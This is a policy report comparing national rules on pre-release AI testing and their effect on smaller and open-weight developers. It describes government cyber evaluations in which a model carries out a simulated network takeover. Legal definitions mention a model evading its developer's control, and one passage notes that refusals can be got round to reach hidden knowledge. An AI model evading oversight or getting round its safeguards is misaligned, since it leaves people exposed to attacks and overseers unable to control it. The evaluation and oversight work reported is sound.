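# How differing national AI testing rules affect smaller developers and open-weight models

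## Pre-release testing and how countries differ on it

A pre-deployment evaluation tests an artificial intelligence (AI) model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before its release. The models tested are mostly large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer. Both developers and governments run these tests. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, counts 11 jurisdictions with an AI safety institute or a similar testing body. Britain and the United States introduced this type of institution in 2023.

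The European Union's AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois place duties on developers of frontier models, the most capable models of their time. Their requirements vary by company, and people disagree about how those differences affect small developers and models that anyone can download.

An evaluation is narrower than a risk assessment. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes a risk assessment as setting out in advance which harms could occur, how severe they would be and how much of them an organisation will accept, and an evaluation as testing whether the failures happen, how often and under what conditions.

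### From a question to a release decision

Whether a model can help with a cyberattack is too broad a question to score, so testers replace it with tasks that a computer can mark. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, describes doing this for a model that the American company Anthropic announced in April 2026. In one kind of task, a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and the score is the share of attempts that succeed. On expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also built a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished all 32 steps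 in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model averaged 16.

The simulated network had no active defenders or defensive software, and Mythos Preview faced no penalty for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The model also failed a second simulation, which centred on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the failure is little evidence of how it would perform against industrial targets.

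A developer needs a threshold to turn a test score into a release decision, preferably one written down before it sees the score. OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the model's risks. At the Critical level, it also requires safeguards during development. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

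OpenAI applied this policy to GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that involve exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that these tasks might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 more recent flaws. Experts also tested the model against a hardened browser and operating system. An earlier assessment had suggested that Astra might be Critical, and OpenAI had delayed parts of its development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September the company announced that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers was to have the advanced cyber functions.

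The evaluation changed the date and terms of the release. But OpenAI had set the threshold itself, and it also judged that its own safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was already rewriting the framework two weeks before the release.

### Testing, publishing, auditing and access

Governments have four ways of getting involved in this process, and the phrase "safety testing" often covers all of them.

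- A duty to test obliges the developer to run evaluations. The EU AI Act imposes one on providers of systemic-risk models, its term for the general-purpose models that carry extra duties.
- A duty to publish obliges the developer to disclose something. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, according to Tam, in *United States*, a lawyer's survey of the American rules.
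- A duty to undergo an audit brings in an outsider. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. They are audits of compliance, and an auditor can often check whether a company kept to its obligations without running the model at all.
- Voluntary access means that a developer lets a government tester try the model before release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, made agreements of this kind with several large companies.

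A company may have let a government institute test its model without publishing anything, or published a long safety framework while testing very little. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) explains that California trusts companies to design their own risk practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, but makes them disclose the evidence and gives public bodies the power to check it. This approach produces information for later laws but does not guarantee that two companies have run the same test.

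Anthropic has shared with members of Congress a draft federal bill that would combine requirements for testing, published safety plans and regular review by registered outside evaluators (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Tam counts several other congressional proposals, some of which would mandate pre-deployment evaluation, and none has become law.

### Open-weight models and smaller developers

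Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the output is good. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and lets people use the model through an app or a programming interface. OpenAI can monitor Astra, stop a suspicious task or restrict a risky account because every request passes through its systems. A developer that has released weights has no such control over the copies, so testing can influence the release only if it is done beforehand.

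"Smaller developer" means a laboratory or firm without the revenue and compliance staff of the largest AI companies. Three groups fit that description, and the rules affect them in different ways:

- laboratories that train modest models, far from the frontier;
- mid-sized laboratories near the frontier, whose models may be large enough to fall under the laws although the company is not;
- firms that modify or host models made by others. A firm that changes someone else's model and then releases or uses the result is a downstream modifier.

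The same test rarely suits every organisation. *A five-step roadmap* recommends basing evaluations on an organisation's role, since the developer of a language model and a company that deploys it need to check different things.

### Four ways in which the rules differ

Fragmentation, in this context, means that jurisdictions differ on one or more of four points.

1. Who must comply. Laws usually approximate "frontier model" by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that went into training. New York's line is 10²⁶ operations, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The EU's is 10²⁵, as Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, reports. A model that took 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train is above the European line and below New York's.
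2. What they must test. The US government's voluntary framework centres on cybersecurity. Korea and Singapore recently ran joint tests of AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf, to see whether they leaked data.
3. Who runs the test. Britain has a government institute with its own tasks and simulated networks. California leaves the choice of method to the company.
4. What evidence the authority accepts. New York asks frontier developers for a transparency report before or at the time of deployment. The EU asks for evaluation under standardised protocols and for technical documentation.

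Ziosi and colleagues point out that California's statute inspired the frameworks in New York and Illinois, so the American state laws are more alike than a list of them suggests. American rules differ more from European rules than from one another.

### Why there is no standard test

AI evaluation lacks standard instructions, so results for the same model can vary between laboratories. By contrast, a laboratory that checks the safety of an electric kettle applies a set voltage, measures how much current leaks to the casing and compares the reading with a limit. A second laboratory following the same instructions should get nearly the same reading.

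The laws require evaluation but say little about how to do it. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires evaluation "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and El Filali and Bedar found little else in the Act about what an evaluation should contain. The risk framework of the US standards agency NIST likewise calls for documented test sets and metrics without defining how much testing is enough. El Filali and Bedar regard this restraint as deliberate, and there is a good case for it because methods change so quickly that a detailed rule would soon be out of date. But each developer then has to work out for itself what the law means, which is harder without specialist staff. Harmonised standards have also been slow to arrive for a related part of the Act, its rules on high-risk AI systems such as recruitment software. The EU postponed those rules partly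 for this reason, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

Test results vary partly because models do better when testers let them work longer. Testers measure this effort in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model could finish the 32-step network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI also estimated how long the cyber tasks that frontier models complete 80% of the time would take a human. The estimate was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Two authorities using different budgets could therefore both be correct while reporting a sevenfold difference in ability.

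Effort is also expensive. AISI found that success on its cyber tasks rises roughly with the logarithm of the budget. If *T* is the number of tokens and *s* the success rate, then

*s* ≈ *a* + *b* log₂ *T*,

where *a* and *b* depend on the model and the tasks. Each doubling of *T* adds the same amount, *b*, to the success rate, so going from 50 to 100 million tokens gains about as much as going from 1 to 2 million did, at fifty times the extra cost. The pattern does not hold everywhere. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and saw large gains in mathematics and cybersecurity, but AISI reports that on a medical benchmark every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

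Test results also depend on the software that connects a model to a task, known as a harness or scaffold, which passes it the task, stores its notes and lets it act. The nonprofit ARC Prize tested Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games with two harnesses. One let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to keep; the other also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the first and 99.9% with the second. Journalists then compared the 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, which came from the more restrictive harness. TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this mistake. The puzzle games don't measure dangerous capabilities, but tests that do also need a harness. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) compared three scaffolds on general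 office-style tasks and found a gap of up to 28 percentage points for one model, but only about 6 for another. This is one researcher's work, the 28-point figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault, and one of the scaffolds had different tools from the others.

The format of the questions also affects the results. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, put the same safety questions to models in multiple-choice and open-ended form, and measured safety differed by about 5 to 20 points. In the open-ended version, models looked less biased and less prone to flattery, but they did worse on a general-knowledge test included for comparison. Part of the difference comes from the marking, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while another AI model graded the open-ended ones. This hardly matters to a regulator, because the marking is part of the test. Gringras concludes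 that a single combined safety score is too unreliable to decide a release.

Even careful test results can quickly become outdated. After its first tests of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version of the model, which completed both simulated networks, including the industrial one that the earlier version had failed to complete.

Better reporting could fix some of this. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers report results across a range of budgets and state their full protocol, and ARC Prize now publishes labelled scores from both harnesses. If everyone did this, an authority could at least tell whether a foreign test was run under conditions like its own. It would still have to choose which conditions to require, and the most informative ones tend to be the most expensive.

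### Two opposing claims

One side holds that differing rules shut small developers out. In *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, a study with funding from Google's charitable arm, Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) argue that firms no longer know which frameworks and standards to follow, or whom to hire to check their compliance. They argue that deliberate overlap between national rules would lower the barriers for newcomers. *A five-step roadmap* suggests that standardised evaluations could have a similar effect. The argument is plausible, although it does not establish how much differing rules cost small firms. Reading a second law and preparing a second report costs a small firm about as much as a large one, and the small firm has less money to cover it.

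The other side replies that the laws already exempt small developers. New York's law applies only above a compute threshold, and only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register and publish a safety framework. Anthropic's proposal, as Baker Botts summarises it, would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A laboratory that trains modest models falls far below all of these thresholds, so differences between the rules affect it little.

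The exemptions look less complete for the other two groups. In New York, a mid-sized laboratory above the compute threshold but below the revenue threshold must still produce a transparency report and report serious incidents within 72 hours, or in some cases 24. New York also counts the compute a developer uses to train a model further, which raises the question of when a downstream modifier becomes a frontier developer. Baker Botts expects vendors' safety testing and incident reporting to shape future contracts between businesses, so customers could demand the same of a small firm that no statute covers.

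## Which laws require testing and which developers they cover

Six sets of binding rules apply, or will apply from January 2027, to companies that develop general-purpose AI models: the EU AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and national rules in China and South Korea. Only China's rules include a numerical pass mark. The EU AI Act requires providers of the largest models to evaluate them and reduce the risks they find. The American laws mainly require companies to publish information, and they require the biggest ones to follow safety plans they write themselves. South Korea requires developers of the largest models to assess the risks and submit the results to a ministry.

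### The EU AI Act

The AI Act has two tiers of duties for model providers. The first, in Article 53, applies to providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation of the model's training, testing and evaluation results, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 does not specify which evaluations to run. As a rule of thumb, European Commission guidelines from July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. This threshold is low enough to include laboratories far from the frontier, although some open-weight models are exempt from part of the article and a separate rule covers modified models.

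Article 55 adds duties for providers of systemic-risk models. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, including through adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against attack. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will.

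The provider can run the evaluation itself. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frameworks by the American think tank CSIS, notes that the Act does not require third-party evaluation. But providers that sign the Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show that they comply with the Act, agree to bring in qualified outside evaluators unless the model is as safe as one already assessed or they have searched and found nobody suitable. Each signatory also agrees to set its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and not to release a model that exceeds it. The European Commission reports that most providers of the most advanced models have signed the Code.

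Both articles have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties during the first year, so its AI Office, which supervises model providers, collected information and discussed compliance with them instead. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, and require a provider to correct a breach or reduce a risk. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

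### California, New York and Illinois

The three American state laws share most of their definitions, often word for word, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, says they look deliberately coordinated. Governor Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with the legislature. Amendments in March 2026 aligned it with SB 53, the California law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider this convergence more important than the remaining differences.

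All three laws apply to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

The laws are concerned with catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model does one of the following:

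- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation, a developer below the revenue threshold must include only its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions on use. The developer could supply all of this without running a safety test. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the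 extent to which third-party evaluators took part.

Large frontier developers must also publish a safety framework describing how they identify dangerous capabilities, apply safeguards, use third parties and review the evidence before deciding to deploy. The laws do not name a test or a score, but they require the developer to "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so a company that promises a particular test in its framework is legally required to run it. A company with a detailed framework can therefore break the law by skipping a test that a vaguer competitor never promised, which might discourage specific commitments. However, a company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

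*Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* (Gluck, 2026) notes that the remaining differences between the two laws may still matter to companies trying to comply with both. The clearest difference is the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that causes injury. California allows 15 days from discovery. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident occurred. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same 72-hour limit but requires the report to go to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

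New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement naming their owners and contacts, and to share the cost of administering the law. Developers must renew the statement every two years in New York and every year in Illinois. California does not require this statement. New York requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject, while the law in California and Illinois only requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" each one.

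#### The Illinois audit

The three laws differ most on the annual audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that only Illinois requires one. The requirement takes effect on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings.

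The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The auditor's report covers whether the company has substantially complied, any material deviations, and the quality of its internal controls. The company publishes a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The law requires the auditor to have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. But the audit only checks compliance, so the auditor could confirm that a company ran every evaluation in its framework without judging whether those evaluations were any good. The audit still makes it harder for a company to claim tests it never ran, which is useful because the other two states rely largely on what the company reports.

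The Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets no later date for publishing transparency reports, but it does not require a safety framework until 2028. For a year, large developers will therefore have to summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This should cause little trouble in practice because California has required a framework since January 2026.

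According to CSIS, the New York and California legislatures both considered requiring third-party scrutiny and dropped the idea. The first version of New York's RAISE Act included the requirement, but it met fierce opposition and was left out of the signed text. California's legislature added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. CSIS concludes that the most demanding state bills have failed, while those that resemble existing industry practice have become law. This helps explain why the American laws specify so little about what a test must contain.

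### China and South Korea

China regulates AI services offered to the public, regardless of the size of the model. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. This covers most public chatbots. The measures don't apply to companies that only do research or that don't offer their models to the public in mainland China.

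A technical document of February 2024, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (TC260-003), sets out how to do the assessment. The provider, or a third party that it hires, carries out the following checks:

- It builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, and needs acceptable answers to at least 90%.
- It samples at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them.
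- It samples at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of them.
- It reads at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data, of which at least 96% must be acceptable.

The provider submits the results with its filing. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

This is the only one of the six regimes in which developers know the required score in advance. But the 31 risks mostly concern what the model says: content that opposes "core socialist values", discrimination, breaches of privacy and commercial rights, and inaccurate answers. A model could score 100% and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. Passing the Chinese test is therefore no evidence of how a model would do on the cyber evaluations described earlier, or vice versa.

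Providers that breach the Chinese measures face penalties under the country's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. If those laws set no penalty, the regulator can issue a warning, order a correction or suspend the service. The filing is probably a greater concern for a new company, which cannot lawfully launch a public service without it.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train and that also meet conditions on how advanced they are and how seriously they could affect people. Developers must identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the system's life and set up a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT, but the Act does not set a score that systems must reach.

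The ministry can order a company to correct a breach and fine it up to 30 million won, about $20,000, if it ignores the order. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. Foreign companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative only if they are fairly large, for example with more than a million daily users in Korea.

### The six regimes compared

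| Rules | Who must comply | Test or report | Who carries it out | Timing | Maximum penalty | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Providers of general-purpose models (guideline: above 10²³ operations) | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data | Provider | New models since August 2025; older ones by August 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher | None |
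| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of systemic-risk models (presumed above 10²⁵, or designated) | Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports | Provider; the AI Office can run its own evaluation | As above; notification within two weeks | As above | None; Code signatories set their own limits |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶); more duties above $500 million revenue | Transparency report; safety framework and risk summaries if large | Developer | In force since January 2026; report by the time of release; incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation, large developers only | None |
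| New York RAISE Act | As California | As California, plus a disclosure statement if large | Developer | In force from January 2027; incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation, large developers only | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California | As New York, plus an annual compliance audit if large | Developer; independent auditor | In force from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028; incidents within 72 hours | As New York | None |
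| China, Interim Measures | Providers of public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | Provider or hired third party; regulator reviews the filing | Before public launch | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | 90% acceptable answers, among others |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Developers of systems at or above 10²⁶ that meet further conditions | Risk assessment and incident management | Developer, which reports to the ministry | In force since January 2026; grace period for fines | 30 million won | None |

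The rules also differ in the harms they cover. CSIS finds that all the American bills it examined focus on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and most add loss of control. The EU also includes large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights, so a company could complete every assessment that California expects without producing any evidence about manipulation for the EU's AI Office.

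### Estimating training compute

Five of the six regimes use training compute to decide which developers they cover. A developer can estimate it before training begins from two numbers it has to choose anyway, the size of the model and the amount of text it will learn from:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Processing a token uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. Working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 operations.

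The formula is approximate. It leaves out the computation used to compare tokens with one another, which becomes significant when the model reads very long texts. For the many recent models that use only some of their parameters for each token, a design called mixture of experts, *N* is the number of parameters used per token. The formula also covers only the main training run, while the American laws also count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. The EU's recitals, the explanatory text at the start of the Act, include those stages too and add the computation a developer uses to generate artificial training data.

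### Three invented models

Consider three models with conventional designs, in which every parameter is in use for every token.

- The small model has 8 billion parameters and learns from 15 trillion tokens: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ operations.
- The middle model has 70 billion parameters and learns from 30 trillion tokens: 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) = 1.26 × 10²⁵ operations.
- The large model has 500 billion parameters and learns from 60 trillion tokens: 6 × (500 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10¹²) = 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations.

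The small model's training compute is below every threshold except the EU's guideline of 10²³ FLOP, which it exceeds sevenfold. Its developer must provide documentation under Article 53 but does not have to evaluate the model for dangerous capabilities, and the American and Korean rules do not apply. If the developer offers the model as a public chatbot in China, it must pass the same security assessment as the developer of the largest model.

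The middle model is 26% above the EU's systemic-risk threshold but only about an eighth of the way to California's. In the EU, its developer must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, mitigate its risks and report serious incidents. In California, New York and Illinois, the developer does not have to publish even the short transparency report. The difference between European and American rules is greatest for laboratories that build models of about this size.

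The large model is above every compute threshold. What its developer must do in the United States depends on its revenue.

The middle model also shows that a small design choice can determine whether the presumption of systemic risk applies. With 70 billion parameters, the model crosses the European line at about 23.8 trillion training tokens. If the developer stopped at 20 trillion, total compute would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ and the presumption would not apply, although the model might be almost as capable. To reach the American line, the developer would have to continue training after the full original run and use nearly seven times as much compute as that run did.

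A mixture-of-experts design makes a still bigger difference. If the large model kept its 500 billion parameters but used only 40 billion for each token, its compute would fall to 6 × (40 × 10⁹) × (60 × 10¹²) = 1.44 × 10²⁵, well below the American line and just above the European one. Two models of the same total size, trained on the same text, can therefore have very different legal duties. Compute is easy to estimate in advance, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do.

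California's legislators seem to have expected this problem. SB 53 directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before they begin training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify it. The EU addresses the same weakness through its power to designate smaller models, which allows it to cover a dangerous model that used little compute but leaves developers near the threshold less certain of their duties.

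### The revenue test

If the developer of the large model earned $200 million last year, all three states would class it as a frontier developer but not a large one. It would have to publish the short transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It would not need a safety framework, a disclosure statement or, in Illinois, an audit. If it earned $2 billion, all of these duties would apply.

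Because the laws measure a developer's size by revenue, a start-up can raise several billion dollars from investors, spend much of it on training and remain below the threshold if it has sold little. Conversely, a small laboratory that belongs to a large corporation counts as large, because the laws add the revenue of its affiliates, meaning companies that control it, that it controls or that have the same owner. The revenue of a minority investor without control is not included.

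The revenue test also affects which developers face civil penalties. In all three laws, the penalties for failing to publish a document, making a misleading statement or failing to report an incident apply only to "a large frontier developer". A mid-sized laboratory with revenue below $500 million has some of the same duties but faces no such penalty for neglecting them. It could still face other legal consequences. California and Illinois protect whistleblowers at every frontier developer, and in California an employee who sues successfully over retaliation can recover legal fees. New York's Department of Financial Services also has broad powers to make and enforce rules.

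New York and Illinois set a separate penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to file a disclosure statement. Only large frontier developers have to file one, and the penalty clause refers to a disclosure "required by this section", so the more natural reading is that it doesn't apply to small firms that host other companies' models. A drafting flaw may still worry those firms. In both texts, the clause begins with "any person" who develops, deploys or operates "a large frontier model", a term that neither law defines, and read alone, those words could seem to include them. The version of New York's code in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* keeps the daily penalty.

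### Relief for small firms in Europe

The AI Act has no revenue test for model providers. A company with €20 million in turnover that trains the middle model has the same Article 55 duties as a company a thousand times its size. Under the recitals, small firms should have simplified ways to comply without excessive cost, but they must still evaluate the model.

The Act also sets a lower cap on fines for small and medium-sized firms, but this cap does not cover fines for providers of general-purpose models. Article 99 caps fines for most breaches of the Act at the higher of a fixed amount and a percentage of turnover. Its sixth paragraph lowers the cap for small firms to the lower of the two, but only for fines "referred to in this Article". Fines for providers of general-purpose models are in Article 101, which has no equivalent paragraph in the Act as adopted. Wilson Sonsini, writing in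 August 2026, still gives the cap for these providers as the higher of the two amounts.

If the lower of the two limits applied, the maximum fine for the company with €20 million in turnover would be 3% of that turnover, or €600,000. Under Article 101 the maximum is €15 million, which is 25 times as much and three quarters of the company's annual turnover. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider proportionality and the gravity and duration of the breach, so a fine near the maximum seems unlikely for a firm this size. The company's lawyers and investors still have to take that maximum into account.

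The fixed amount of €15 million matters only for firms with turnover below €500 million, because above that level 3% of turnover is higher. This threshold happens to be close to the revenue threshold in the American laws. Developers below roughly this size are exempt from the main civil penalties in the United States, but in Europe the maximum fine takes a larger share of turnover the smaller the firm is. Europe's maximum fines are also higher for very large companies, but much less threatening to them. A company with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of €300 million in Europe, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

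The American states offer some relief beyond the revenue test. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic AI research. California's SB 53 provides for a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster intended to widen access to computing power, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. In SB 53's opening findings, the legislature says it aims not to burden smaller companies behind the frontier, but adds that their models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and that further legislation may be needed.

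China's rules do not exempt small developers, but a firm that builds its service on another company's already filed model can usually complete a simpler local registration. This makes it easier to use an approved model than to train a new one.

### First use of the EU's powers

The AI Office began using its new powers within the month, sending requests for information to more than 30 providers of general-purpose models in late August 2026, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. A request for information is the mildest of the Office's formal powers, but a provider that fails to answer, or that supplies incorrect or misleading information, can be fined up to the same €15 million or 3% cap.

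The AI Office can ask a company about its copyright policy even if the company's model is far below the systemic-risk threshold, because Article 53 requires such a policy. A smaller developer with no duty to run dangerous-capability tests may therefore still need someone who can answer a regulator's formal questions.

Smaller firms can also file complaints against larger ones. A firm that builds its product on someone else's model can complain to the European Commission if it believes the model's provider has breached Articles 53 to 55, according to the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). It might complain, for instance, that the provider withheld technical information it needs. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a separate tool for people who work with model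 providers to report violations securely.

It is uncertain how much testing the AI Office will do itself. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain, which found the Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With fewer people, the Office will probably rely more on providers' reports on their own evaluations. Lawfare also notes that the proposed delay to the Act's rules on high-risk systems did not directly affect the Office's powers over model providers.

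CSIS reports that a US executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states whose AI laws the administration considers onerous. Under its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. Until a court or Congress intervenes, developers have to treat the state laws as binding.

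## Voluntary government testing and who gets it

Government testers in the United States and Britain see unreleased models because developers choose to share them. Five companies have announced testing agreements with the US government: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. None of them is a smaller developer. A developer without an agreement has to hire a private evaluator or test its models itself, and it may not be able to find out what the government tests for.

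### How testing by agreement works

The American tester is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the standards agency NIST. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. The new name uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The center announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026.

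NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes what the agreements allow. The process has four steps:

1. The developer and the center sign an agreement that covers information-sharing and allows for testing on classified systems.
2. The developer gives the center access to a model before the public has it, often in a version with reduced or no safeguards.
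3. The center's staff test the model, sometimes with specialists from other agencies.
4. The testers share their findings, and the developer decides what to fix and when to release.

The version without safeguards matters because a model that refuses dangerous requests can score badly on a test of dangerous knowledge while still having that knowledge. Anyone who got around the refusals could use it. Testers use the version without safeguards to learn what the model can do, and the normal version to learn how well the safeguards hold.

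Britain's AISI works in much the same way. It found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have let users get help with biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all before releasing the model in 2025, according to an essay from CEPA, a think tank. AISI had no power to make OpenAI do so. Government institutes also have national security information that developers lack, according to the same essay. A large company can make up for some of this by employing its own weapons specialists, but a small one usually can't, so it would probably learn more from government tests than the companies that now get them.

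### The unpublished American framework

An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a second route. It put the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, in charge of a classified set of tests for hacking ability. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". As Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains, the order also called for a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

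- ask the government whether a model it is developing is a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it;
- help the government choose those trusted partners, who use the model early, partly to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

The order says that none of this authorises a compulsory licence.

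Unlike the compute thresholds in the state laws, the federal threshold depends on results in secret tests, so a developer may not know whether it is covered until the government has examined the model. The public also had no chance to comment on the criteria, although it usually does when a federal agency sets standards.

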